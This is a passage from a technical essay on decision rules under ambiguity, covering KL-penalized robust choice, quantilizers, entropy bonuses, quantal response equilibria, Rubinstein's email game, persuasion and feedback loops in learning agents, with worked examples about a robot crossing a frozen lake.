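When x is above 1/2, the worst q in the band is p - r, and raising x helps only if p - r is above 1/2. When x is below 1/2, the worst q is p + r, and lowering x helps only if p + r is below 1/2. If p is within r of 1/2, the agent does best to toss a fair coin (x = 1/2), since its average payoff is then 0 whatever q is. As p rises, the single jump in x is therefore replaced by two jumps of half the size, from 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/2 - r and from 1/2 to 1 at p = 1/2 + r.

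A soft penalty can remove them. Instead of limiting q to a band, we let it take any value but add t × KL(q, p) to the payoff, where

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 - q) log((1 - q)/(1 - p)).

A q far from the estimate then counts as the worst case only if it does enough damage to outweigh the penalty. Write z for 2x - 1, so that the average payoff is z if the event happens and -z if it doesn't. Minimizing over q gives

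-t log(p exp(-z/t) + (1 - p) exp(z/t)).

The agent wants to make the expression inside the logarithm as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives exp(2z/t) = p/(1 - p), so

2x - 1 = (t/2) log(p/(1 - p)),

cut off at -1 and 1. This is continuous in p.

| Estimate p | Argmax | Band of 0.05 with randomizing | KL penalty, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.46 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
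| 0.50 | either | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.54 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smoothness comes from the curvature of the penalty. A hard KL ball is just a band whose width depends on p, so it produces the two half-size jumps again. A penalty of t times the total variation distance has no curvature, and with t = 1 the agent's x still jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at p = 1/2. The two KL versions are closely related, though. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) computes the floor over a KL ball of radius ρ, for payoffs of the same form as the bet's, as the maximum over λ of

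-λρ - λ log E[exp(-payoff/λ)],

which is the penalized formula with an extra step that chooses the weight λ. With a fixed weight, the policy is smooth. With a fixed radius, the weight changes with the policy and the jumps return.

Making the agent more cautious can make its choices less smooth. With the KL penalty, x changes with p at a rate of t/(4p(1 - p)). A large t makes the agent trust its estimate, so the rule is steep around p = 1/2, while a small t makes it hedge until it is nearly certain and then move to a full bet within a narrow range of p. The Lipschitz constant is about 2.4 at t = 1 and at least about 2.2 for every t, whereas a softmax policy's constant can be made arbitrarily small by raising the temperature.

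On the lake, the same calculation gives a probability of crossing of

(t/100) log(p/(9(1 - p))),

cut off at 0 and 1. With t = 100, the robot never crosses below p = 0.9, crosses 12% of the time at 0.91 and 75% at 0.95, and always crosses from about 0.961. Unlike a softmax robot, it is continuous without ever walking onto ice that it considers a bad bet. The net's owner gains only near the threshold, because the penalty concerns errors about the ice.

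### How far a robust choice can move

Tsang and Shehadeh prove a general theorem that explains why the penalty works and the band doesn't. They study a compromise that gives weight 1 - θ to the expected cost under the estimate and weight θ to the worst expected cost over the ambiguity set. On the lake with a band of 0.05, this puts the threshold at 0.9 + 0.05θ. Under mild conditions, changing θ by d changes the lowest achievable cost by at most 2Cd, where C is a bound on expected costs.

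For the solutions they need a growth condition, which requires that an action at distance D from the nearest best action costs at least τD² more. The best actions at the new θ are then at most

√(6Cd/τ)

from the set of best actions at the old one.

Suppose a change in belief moves every floor by at most e. By the argument behind the 2e bound on regret, the new best action's old floor was at most 2e below the highest old floor. The growth condition then puts the new best action within √(2e/τ) of the nearest old best action. Because of the square root, this bound is continuous but not Lipschitz. With τ = 1, a change of 0.0001 in the floors allows the best action to move by about 0.014.

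For two separate actions at distance 1, τ is the margin between their floors. The bound is below 1 when this margin exceeds 2e, which is the earlier margin condition applied to floors. Near the robust robot's threshold of 0.95, τ shrinks to zero and the bound allows a jump. In the bet, the curved KL penalty keeps τ positive.

Related results also treat value and choice separately. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that if the uncertainty set is Lipschitz in its input, so is the robust value. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025) notes that a continuous optimal value is not enough for a quantitative bound on solutions, and uses a growth function to get one. For robust linear problems, *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) proves that the optimal value and the set of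 solutions within ε of the best are Lipschitz in the uncertainty set. Its results for exact solutions are only qualitative.

The result about near-best solutions suggests another way to smooth a choice when actions lie on a scale. The investor discussed earlier earns c × a from a position a between -1 and 1, and jumps from one end to the other as c passes zero. If c is at least ε/2, the positions within ε of the best run from 1 - ε/c to 1. An investor who takes the midpoint of this range holds 1 - ε/(2c), which falls continuously to 0 as c falls to ε/2. When c is between -ε/2 and ε/2, every position is within ε of the best, so the midpoint is 0. This rule earns at most ε/2 less than the best position and has a Lipschitz constant of 2/ε.

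### When a coin toss helps

The bettor gained from randomizing, but a lake robot with a hard band would not, because the detour already guarantees it at least 0. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (2019), Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann examine when a random decision beats every deterministic one. An agent that maximizes expected utility never gains from randomizing if there is no ambiguity. But they prove that for any ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem with ambiguity in which randomizing is strictly better.

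The simplest example is the Ellsberg urn. A player names red or blue, draws a ball, and loses $1 if it has the named colour and wins $1 otherwise. If the player knows nothing about the proportions, naming either colour has a worst-case expected value of -$1, but choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected value of $0 whatever the urn contains. In a larger example, a manager chooses one of five projects whose chances of success are ambiguous. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million, and a lottery over three projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises this to $1.48 million.

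Randomizing helps only when the agent can't take an intermediate action. Delage and colleagues show that it brings no benefit if the set of options and the measure of risk are both convex. A bettor who could stake any amount between -1 and 1 would stake z directly instead of flipping a coin, and the KL formula would then give a stake that varies smoothly with p.

The benefit of randomizing also depends on what the worst case can affect. In the bet, q could depend on x but not on how the coin fell. If the KL penalty instead applies to the joint distribution of the coin and the event, the worst case can tilt both. The expression inside the logarithm becomes x × A + (1 - x) × B, where A is its value for a sure bet on the event and B is its value for a sure bet against it. This is linear in x, so the best x is 0 or 1, and the agent's choice again jumps at p = 1/2. Delage and colleagues prove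 more generally that randomizing never helps an agent that scores its whole lottery with a divergence penalty of this kind. The smooth rule therefore needs a coin that nothing in the environment can predict or influence.

### Errors in the utility function

So far the ambiguity set has covered only beliefs, and no set of beliefs about the ice contains the missing fishing net. An agent can also guard against errors in its utility function. Suppose its stated utility is U, the true utility V is unknown, and the agent assumes only that the two are close on typical actions. Taking averages over the base distribution, it assumes

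(average of |U - V|ᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ ε.

This is an Lᵖ norm, with the exponent written as k because p already stands for a probability. A larger k penalizes large errors on rare actions more heavily.

Let g(a) be the factor by which a policy raises the base probability of action a. The policy's expected V is its expected U minus the base average of (U - V) × g. By Hölder's inequality, that average is at most ε times the size of g, measured with the exponent j for which 1/k + 1/j = 1, and some V in the set reaches this limit. The agent therefore maximizes

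expected U - ε × (average of gʲ)^(1/j).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best g is proportional to max(U - b, 0)ᵏ⁻¹ for some cutoff b. This formula covers three rules from the previous sections.

- At k = 1, g is constant above the cutoff and zero below it, so the agent is a quantilizer.
- At k = 2, g rises linearly from the cutoff. This is the same ramp shape as the rule that Huang and colleagues proposed for language models.
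- As k goes to infinity, the best action dominates, and the agent takes an argmax over the actions that the base distribution allows.

With finitely many actions, the policy is continuous whenever 1 < k < ∞, because the penalty is then strictly convex and only one policy is optimal. The policy jumps at k = 1 and k = ∞. In the bet, with equal base weights and ε = 0.1, the k = 1 rule is the same as randomizing with a hard band of 0.05. At k = 2, x rises continuously from 0 at p = 0.465 to 1 at p = 0.535.

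The k = 1 result differs from an ordinary quantilizer in that the agent's assumption fixes ε, and the fraction q then depends on the utilities. If utilities are uniform on 0 to 100 under the base distribution, q is √(ε/50), so ε = 0.5 gives a 0.1-quantilizer. On the lake, the trusted person crosses one time in 100. With ε = 0.05, the robot copies the person when p is between about 0.90 and 0.95, and crosses every time above 0.95. In effect, q drops from 1 to 0.01 as p passes 0.95, so the limit on harm becomes a hundred times weaker.

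Leaving out the net causes an average error of 0.3 under the base distribution. A robot with ε = 0.05 therefore assumes there is no net. With ε = 0.3, crossing every time would require 100p - 90 to exceed 30, which is impossible, so the robot never crosses more often than the person does. This protects the net even though the robot's model leaves it out, but only because somebody chose a large enough ε.

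### The entropy bonus as insurance

Softmax policies have a worst-case reading too. Suppose an adversary may lower the utility of each of n actions by an amount d(a), which can be negative, as long as the average of exp(d(a)/T) over the actions is at most 1. Against a policy π, the most damaging choice is

d(a) = T log(n × π(a)),

which lowers the actions that the policy favours and raises the others. The policy's expected utility falls by T log n minus T times its entropy. Since T log n is the same for every policy, maximizing the floor is the same as maximizing expected utility plus the entropy bonus, and the softmax policy does this.

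Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, use an example with two actions worth 2 and 1. At temperature 1, softmax takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary above would change both utilities to 1.62, so the agent's worst-case expected utility is 1.62. For an agent that always took the better action, it would be 2 - log 2 = 1.31.

Eysenbach and Levine prove the equivalence for long tasks, where the adversary can see the policy before choosing the rewards. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact sets of reward errors for several kinds of entropy. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such equivalences to solve robust problems by training agents on regularized objectives. *If MaxEnt RL is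 the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows the converse, that any reward-robust problem has a matching entropy-regularized one, but this is less useful because finding the matching problem's reward function requires solving the robust problem first.

Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to handle. Eysenbach and Levine prove only that the entropy-regularized objective is a lower bound on a robust objective with a different reward. To be robust for a reward r, the agent must train on a pessimistic reward that contains log r and a term for the randomness of the next state. *Entropy Regularization Improves Policy Robustness in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Acero and colleagues, 2026) removes the next-state term for agents that act in continuous time. Its lower bound covers joint errors in rewards and transitions, and a stronger entropy bonus covers a larger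 set of errors.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the estimated transitions can exactly match the effect of a worst case over transitions. If every reward is zero, transition errors can't reduce the agent's return, so the bonus would have to be zero, and since it doesn't depend on the rewards, it would have to be zero for all other rewards too. Ashlag and colleagues also show that entropy bonuses can make an agent's worst outcomes arbitrarily worse.

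In experiments, an entropy bonus has given mixed protection against changes in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg and then searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Agents with and without the bonus coped with small shifts, only the agent with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and both failed beyond that. In another test, only the largest entropy coefficient protected against large disturbances. Ashlag and colleagues note that a policy with an entropy bonus tends to add noise around a single route, so a large obstacle on that route can make it fail. Rewarding the agent for visiting a variety of states leads it to use several routes. Cao and colleagues report that their policies outperformed greedy ones in queueing networks and market making when the dynamics changed.

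### Would a reflective agent keep its randomness?

A common objection to softmax policies and quantilizers is that they may not survive self-modification. The expected utility of choosing randomly among actions is the probability-weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the best action's. An agent that maximizes expected utility would therefore gain by deleting any random step that sometimes picks a worse action, and would remove the smooth rule once it was capable enough to rewrite its own code that way.

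The results on worst-case choice answer part of this objection, which assumes that the agent scores policies by a single expected utility. An agent that scores them by a floor can strictly prefer to randomize. In the example with utilities 2 and 1, deleting the random step would lower the floor from 1.62 to 1.31, so the agent has a reason to keep it. A quantilizer that thinks its utility function may be wrong in the k = 1 sense also has a reason to keep its random step.

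However, the agent may change its mind once it sees the result of the draw. Delage and colleagues describe a manager who penalizes below-average results, so a lower score is better. Her best lottery picks project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with 19%, for a score of -0.69. Once the draw is known, project 1 scores -0.52 and project 4 scores 1.13. Project 2, which was not in the lottery, scores -0.53, so she now prefers it whichever project was drawn. They suggest she commit in advance, for example by letting a third party carry out the draw or agreeing to pay a penalty for deviating.

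An agent can also avoid the problem by continuing to judge its whole plan after the coin toss. In the bet at p = 1/2 with a band of 0.05, suppose heads means betting on the event and tails means betting against it. After heads, either bet by itself has a floor of -0.1, so an agent that judged only its remaining options would want to toss again after every toss. If the agent judges the whole plan, switching sides after heads would change the plan to "always bet against" and lower its floor from 0 to -0.1, so the agent bets on the event as planned. The drawback is that its choice now depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails.

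This reply works only for agents that judge actions by their worst case. If a designer adds a softmax step to an agent that judges actions by plain expected utility, the original objection still applies.

### Conservatism and the size of the set

Critics of robust optimization often call it too cautious. Tsang and Shehadeh note that the worst distribution in many standard ambiguity sets is concentrated on a few points, even when the true distribution is probably spread out. In a stock-ordering problem where the planner knows only the mean and variance of demand, the worst distribution has just two possible values. With a band of more than 0.1, the lake robot is too cautious to cross even when its estimate is 1. With a band of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.949, it goes round although the true probability may be 0.999, which would give a regret of 9.9. An argmax robot whose error is also at most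 0.05 never has a regret above 5.

Trusting the sample tends to give too optimistic an estimate of the true optimal value, and guarding against the worst case tends to give one that is too pessimistic. One remedy is a compromise between the two with weight θ. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that this can give an unbiased estimate for a suitable θ.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study agents that consider many ambiguity sets at once and learn which ones fit. They give the example of a household robot that can predict objects with a single probability distribution but people only with a set of distributions. An agent that has low regret against every set in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest floor among the sets that are true of its environment. If the ice always holds with probability at least 0.95, a low-regret robot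 whose class includes that hypothesis will eventually average at least about 5 per trip. In the special cases they work out, total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks to zero. Their algorithms are not computationally efficient, and a robot that falls through the ice may be unable to continue learning.

The radius can look arbitrary. In the lake example, the threshold is 0.9 plus the radius, so at an estimate of 0.95, a tiny change in the radius around 0.05 reverses the choice. Robust satisficing requires choosing a target instead of a radius.

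Data can sometimes justify a radius. If the robot's estimate is the share of independent crossings on which similar ice held, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 600 crossings give 95% confidence that the true probability is at most 0.05 below the estimate. The radius can shrink as the data grow. This doesn't work if the ice has changed since those crossings, and it doesn't cover errors that the data can't reveal, such as the missing net.

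Rare events further increase the amount of data an agent needs. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that the difficulty of learning a KL-robust policy depends jointly on the radius of the uncertainty set, the discount factor and the smallest positive transition probability. Even at a constant radius, very small probabilities can greatly increase the variance of the estimates, because the worst case gives extra weight to events that the agent has hardly seen.

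Another option is to tune the amount of robustness during training. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose observations an adversary can disturb. They bound the resulting loss by an expression that includes the KL divergence between the agent's normal policy and its policy under the worst disturbance. Earlier methods in effect fix the weight on such a penalty in advance. Andam and colleagues instead turn the penalty into a constraint and adjust the weight as the policy learns, though someone still has to choose how strict the constraint is.

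## When beliefs depend on choices

The decision rules examined so far take an agent's beliefs as given and turn them into an action. Often the action also affects the beliefs. An opponent may anticipate the action, and an agent that learns from experience gets data only about the places it visits. When such an agent's choice jumps, its beliefs can jump too, and the new beliefs may favour a different choice.

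### Matching pennies and mixed strategies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. If the first player thinks the second will show heads with probability q, heads is worth q and tails is worth 1 - q. The first player's best response is tails when q is below 1/2 and heads when it is above. The second player's best response jumps from heads to tails when their probability that the first will show heads rises past 1/2.

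A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the others. If the players can't randomize, matching pennies has no equilibrium, because the loser would win by showing the other side of the coin.

If best responses were continuous, an equilibrium would have to exist. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps at least one point to itself, and such a point of the players' best-response map is an equilibrium. When players can randomize, best responses are still not continuous, but a vertical line now joins the two levels of the graph, because every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is a best response at q = 1/2.

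Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this case because it allows each point to have a set of responses instead of a single one, as long as the sets are nonempty, compact and convex and vary upper hemicontinuously. The maximum theorem guarantees the upper hemicontinuity, and the sets are convex because any mixture of two best policies is also best. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can randomize. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

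At this equilibrium, both players face an exact tie between heads and tails. A randomly drawn reward function almost never produces a tie, but an opponent can, because a player who favoured either side would lose more often. The tie also makes the equilibrium sensitive to small errors in belief. If the first player believed that q was 0.501 instead of 0.5, the best response would be to show heads every time.

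### Quantal response equilibrium

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed an equilibrium for players who make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probability that a player chooses an action rises smoothly with the action's expected utility, which is calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. In the most common version, called logit, every player uses a softmax policy.

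Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that such an equilibrium exists, because the responses are continuous. Quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature goes to zero, but they can fit human behaviour better than Nash equilibria do. In one laboratory game, two players each chose whether to insist or give way. If exactly one insisted, that player got 6 and the other got 2. Otherwise, both got nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player gives way 25% of the time. The quantal response equilibrium at a temperature of 2.5 predicts about 40%, and the observed rate was 37%. Goeree and colleagues caution that a temperature that fits one experiment may not fit another.

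Matching pennies has exactly one quantal response equilibrium at every positive temperature, in which both players toss a fair coin. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) gives a short proof of uniqueness for a class of zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. (Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff puts matching pennies in this class without changing any softmax probability.) If p and q are both equilibria, then by the softmax formula, T × (log p - log q) equals the difference in expected utilities for each player, up to a constant. When both sides are multiplied by p - q and summed over all actions and players, the left side becomes T times the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between p and q in both directions. The right side becomes zero, because one player's gains are the others' losses. The divergences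 are therefore zero, so p and q are the same.

### Smooth responses, abrupt equilibria

When players gain by doing the same thing, smooth responses don't guarantee a smooth equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses A with probability x, A is worth x and B is worth 1 - x, a difference of 2x - 1. In a symmetric equilibrium, x must therefore satisfy

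x = 1/(1 + exp(-(2x - 1)/T)).

There are no asymmetric equilibria, because each player's probability of choosing A rises with the other's. If the first player chose A less often than the second, the first would face the partner more likely to choose A, and so should choose A more often than the second, which is a contradiction.

One solution is always x = 1/2. The right side has its steepest slope there, 1/(2T). If T is at least 0.5, this slope is at most 1 and the two sides meet only once. If T is lower, they meet three times:

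| Temperature | Probability of A in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.24, 0.50, 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.50, 0.98 |

In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) study players who learn the values of their actions from experience and choose by softmax. They show that when there are three symmetric equilibria, the middle one is unstable and the starting point determines which of the other two the players reach.

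A tiny change in payoffs can then greatly change the players' choices. Suppose T is 0.4 and both players start at x = 1/2. If A pays a bonus of one millionth, they end up choosing A 86% of the time. If B pays the bonus instead, they end up choosing A 14% of the time. The players do equally well either way, but somebody who depends on their choosing A is worse off when B pays the bonus.

The equilibrium can also jump after the players have settled. If they start at the equilibrium with x = 0.14, a growing bonus for A gradually raises x to 0.28. When the bonus passes about 0.062, that equilibrium disappears and the players move to x = 0.89. Removing the bonus lowers x only to 0.86. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes a benign use of it, in which a government gradually changes tax rates and then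 restores them, leaving both players better off.

Changing the temperature can have the same effect. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that an infinitesimal change in temperature can radically change the number and stability of equilibria. They prove that a period of extra randomness can multiply or divide the players' eventual payoffs by any factor, depending on the game. For example, suppose two hunters get 6 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter nothing. At a high enough temperature, only one equilibrium remains, and Kianercy and Galstyan find that it favours the action that does better against a partner who chooses at random. Here that is stag, which averages 3 against 2.5 for hare. Hunters stuck on hare can therefore switch to stag by raising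 the temperature and then lowering it again. But if a lone hare hunter got 5 instead of 3, hare would do better against a random partner, and the same procedure would move stag hunters to hare.

### When feedback stays under control

The temperature threshold is a special case of a general condition. Suppose the agent's choice is Lipschitz in its beliefs with constant L, and its beliefs, after everyone else has reacted, are Lipschitz in its choice with constant K. Going from choice to beliefs and back to choice then multiplies the difference between any two choices by at most L × K. If this product is below 1, the process is a contraction, so it has exactly one equilibrium, and repeated adjustment converges to it from any starting point.

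The equilibrium is then also stable under outside changes. If a change in payoffs would move each response by at most d while everything else stayed fixed, it moves the equilibrium by at most

d/(1 - LK).

In the matching game, the difference in expected utility changes by 2 for each unit of change in x, and a softmax choice between two actions at temperature T changes by at most 1/(4T) for each unit of that difference. The product of these two rates is 1/(2T), which is below 1 when T is above 0.5. At T = 0.6 the product is 0.83, so feedback can make the effect of a small change in payoffs six times as large.

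For games with several players, *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) requires the matrix of the players' sensitivities to each other to have a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows per round.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since matching pennies has only one equilibrium even when the product is large. However, if both players keep responding in full to each other's latest policy, they converge to that equilibrium only when the temperature T is at least 0.5. At lower temperatures, their policies cycle. Players who adjust gradually, as in Kianercy and Galstyan's model, converge at any positive temperature.

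### The electronic mail game

Beliefs about other players' beliefs can have a similar effect. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, considers two players who need to coordinate and can communicate only by a slightly unreliable channel. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* has two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. There are two possible states:

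- In the ordinary state, which has probability 0.51, they get 2 each if both choose A, and A is the best choice for anyone who knows the state.
- In the special state, which has probability 0.49, they get 2 each if both choose B. Choosing A pays 0, and choosing B alone costs 4.

Only Lizzi learns the state. In the special state, the two computers automatically exchange messages: Lizzi's sends one to Joanna's, Joanna's confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε, say 0.01, of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

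1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the state is ordinary and chooses A.

2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is ordinary or Lizzi's first message got lost. The ordinary state now has a probability of 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or 99%. Joanna expects about 2 from A and at best about -3.9 from B, so she chooses A.

3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows that the state is special. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation got lost, with probability (1 - ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Lizzi therefore expects at most -4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975 = -1.015 from B. She gets 0 from A, so she chooses A.

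4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she is in the same position. Her confirmation has probably been lost, and if so, Lizzi chooses A. Joanna therefore also chooses A, and the argument repeats for every higher number of messages.

For every positive ε, both players choose A and get 0 in the special state, however many messages get through. If ε were zero, the state would be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Both choosing B would then be an equilibrium worth 2 to each player, and both choosing A would also be an equilibrium. The set of equilibria therefore shrinks abruptly when ε becomes positive, much as the set of best actions shrinks when a tie breaks.

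Whether the departure from common knowledge is tiny depends on how one measures it. After a hundred messages, a long chain of statements of the form "Lizzi knows that Joanna knows" is true. But each player still thinks her own last message was more likely lost than not, and that doubt is large.

Whether the players can coordinate depends greatly on how they communicate. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate if messages seldom fail. Suppose, for example, that the mediator sends each player one message in the special state, and each message fails independently with probability ε. A player who receives her message and expects the other to choose B on receiving his gets 2(1 - ε) - 4ε = 2 - 6ε from B on average, which is positive when ε is below 1/3. The players can therefore coordinate with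 far less shared knowledge than Lizzi and Joanna have. However, *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing of messages and more than two players.

### The value of persuading someone

The maximum theorem guarantees that an agent's own expected value is continuous, but it doesn't guarantee this for the payoff of someone who depends on the agent's choice, like the owner of the fishing net. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) study a sender who decides in advance what information to reveal and a receiver who updates on it and acts. They ask when the best result the sender can achieve is continuous in the receiver's utilities.

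In their example, a job candidate is qualified with probability 0.5 and chooses who will write her references. The recruiter can reject her (worth 0 to her), offer a short contract (worth 0.1) or offer a long one (worth 1). He likes both contracts equally if he is certain she is qualified, and otherwise prefers the short one to the long one. If the references reveal the truth and he breaks ties in her favour, she gets the long contract half the time, for an expected value of 0.5. But if he values the long contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and her expected value falls below 0.1.

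Gradwohl and colleagues prove that the sender's value is continuous exactly when she has an optimal strategy that leads only to beliefs meeting two conditions:

- The action she wants is also best for the receiver throughout a region of beliefs with full dimension, and not just at a point or along an edge.
- If other actions give the receiver the same utility in every state, they are equally good for her at that belief.

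The first condition lets the sender move the receiver safely past a threshold by providing slightly stronger evidence. The job candidate can't do this, because no evidence is stronger than certainty.

The same conditions determine whether a sender who doesn't know the receiver's exact utilities can still get nearly the same value. These conditions hold for all receiver utilities except a set of measure zero. Gradwohl and colleagues warn against relying on this too much, because exceptions arise naturally. For example, an official may approve an application only when certain that the applicant is competent, or a fund may see a mix of loan and investment as its best option only when it is indifferent between the two. The error the sender can tolerate also varies between problems, and no single positive bound works for all of them.

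### Learning from one's own behaviour

A single agent can create the same kind of loop when it learns from data that its own policy generates. Suppose a robot meets two lakes that it can't tell apart. Crossing is worth 2 at the first lake and -4 at the second, and going round is worth 0 at both. The robot reaches the second lake only if it crosses the first, and it uses the average reward of its recent crossings as its single estimate of what crossing is worth.

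If the robot crosses with probability x, it makes x crossings of the first lake and x² of the second per trip on average, so its estimate approaches

(2 - 4x)/(1 + x).

A greedy robot that crosses 5% of the time to explore arrives at an estimate of 1.7 and starts crossing 95% of the time. It then reaches the second lake on most trips, its estimate falls to -0.9, and it goes back to avoiding the ice. It repeats this cycle forever, although neither lake changes. A softmax robot at T = 0.5 also cycles, between crossing about 15% and 92% of the time. At T = 1, it settles at crossing 50% of the time.

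Perkins and Precup (2002), in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, prove that a small enough Lipschitz constant prevents such cycles. Their agent repeatedly learns approximate action values under a fixed policy, then computes a new policy from those values. They show that the learned values are Lipschitz in the policy, so if the new policy is Lipschitz in the values with a small enough constant, the loop is a contraction and the policies converge to the same limit from any starting point. Earlier work had shown only that continuous rules give some learning methods a point where they could settle, not that they reach it.

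The theorem also requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other under every policy, so it can't have irreversible accidents. Its value estimates must be linear in a set of independent features, and it must finish learning those estimates before each change of policy. It must also take every action with at least some fixed probability in every state, however bad the action looks.

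Perkins and Precup don't say how small the policy's Lipschitz constant must be, because the limit depends on the environment's transition probabilities and rewards, which the agent doesn't know. They suggest starting with a large constant and lowering it whenever the loop fails to contract. They also give an example in which the policy is Lipschitz, but its constant is too large for the algorithm to converge.

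Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a small constant limits how strongly the agent can favour a much better action. The robot with two lakes settles at x = 1/2, where it earns 2x - 4x² = 0 per trip, the same as if it never crossed. Crossing a quarter of the time would earn 0.25. Settling is still better than cycling at T = 0.5, where the robot loses about 0.7 per trip on average.

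A later method, from *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025), doesn't need a smooth policy. It keeps greedy choice, which causes policy churn in game-playing agents, but changes how the agent estimates values. Each new estimate must be at least as high as the last one everywhere, but no higher than the value from looking one step ahead under the current policy. If the first estimate is suitably pessimistic, the estimates can only rise and never exceed the policy's true value, so they must converge. The policy can still jump and temporarily get worse, but its value can't fall below the estimate. The method doesn't relax the condition that Perkins and Precup set for their own algorithm.

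### Becoming surer of one's own choice

An agent's choice can also be evidence about facts it doesn't affect. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, using the agent's current beliefs about facts that the action can't influence. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives the example of a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two generals, on the left or the right, has orders to burn it, and the traveller can stop only one. The traveller knows from history that the library burned, so whichever general he stops, the other must have had the orders.

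Let x be the traveller's probability that he will stop the left general. The right general then has the orders with probability x, so stopping the right one saves the library with probability x and stopping the left one saves it with probability 1 - x. If he expects to stop the right general, causal decision theory recommends stopping the left one. As he becomes surer that he will stop the left one, x rises past 1/2 and the theory recommends stopping the right one instead. He is in effect playing matching pennies against himself, and his beliefs are in equilibrium only at x = 1/2.

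Other decisions reinforce themselves, like the matching game. Suppose only the well-being of actual people counts, and a doctor must choose which of two embryos to fertilise. The one she chooses will become a person with a life worth living, and the other person will never exist, so won't count. The more certain she is of fertilising the left embryo, the better that choice looks, and the same is true of the right one. Her probability of choosing the left embryo has three equilibria, at 0, 1/2 and 1.

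Gallow finds this troubling because an option the theory permits stops being permitted as soon as the agent takes it. He calls a decision theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. Evidential decision theory, which uses these conditional probabilities directly, is stable. Stability does not guarantee continuity, since under evidential decision theory the lake robot should still switch at p = 0.9. Stability only prevents the agent's expectations about its own choice from changing the advice.

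Stability conflicts with Leonard Savage's sure thing principle. The principle says that if an event is causally independent of the agent's choice, and two options are equally rational if the event doesn't happen, the agent can compare the options by supposing that the event does happen. For instance, someone offered a bet that the world will end tonight can ignore the case in which it ends, because nobody will collect on the bet in that case.

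Gallow proves that no stable theory satisfies the principle if it also meets two modest assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if it always yields less than some fixed amount and every other option always yields more than that amount. The second is that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like the same amount guaranteed. A weaker form of the principle, which covers only options with identical outcomes whenever the event doesn't happen, leads to the same conflict if the agent can also ignore options ruled out by the first assumption when comparing the rest.

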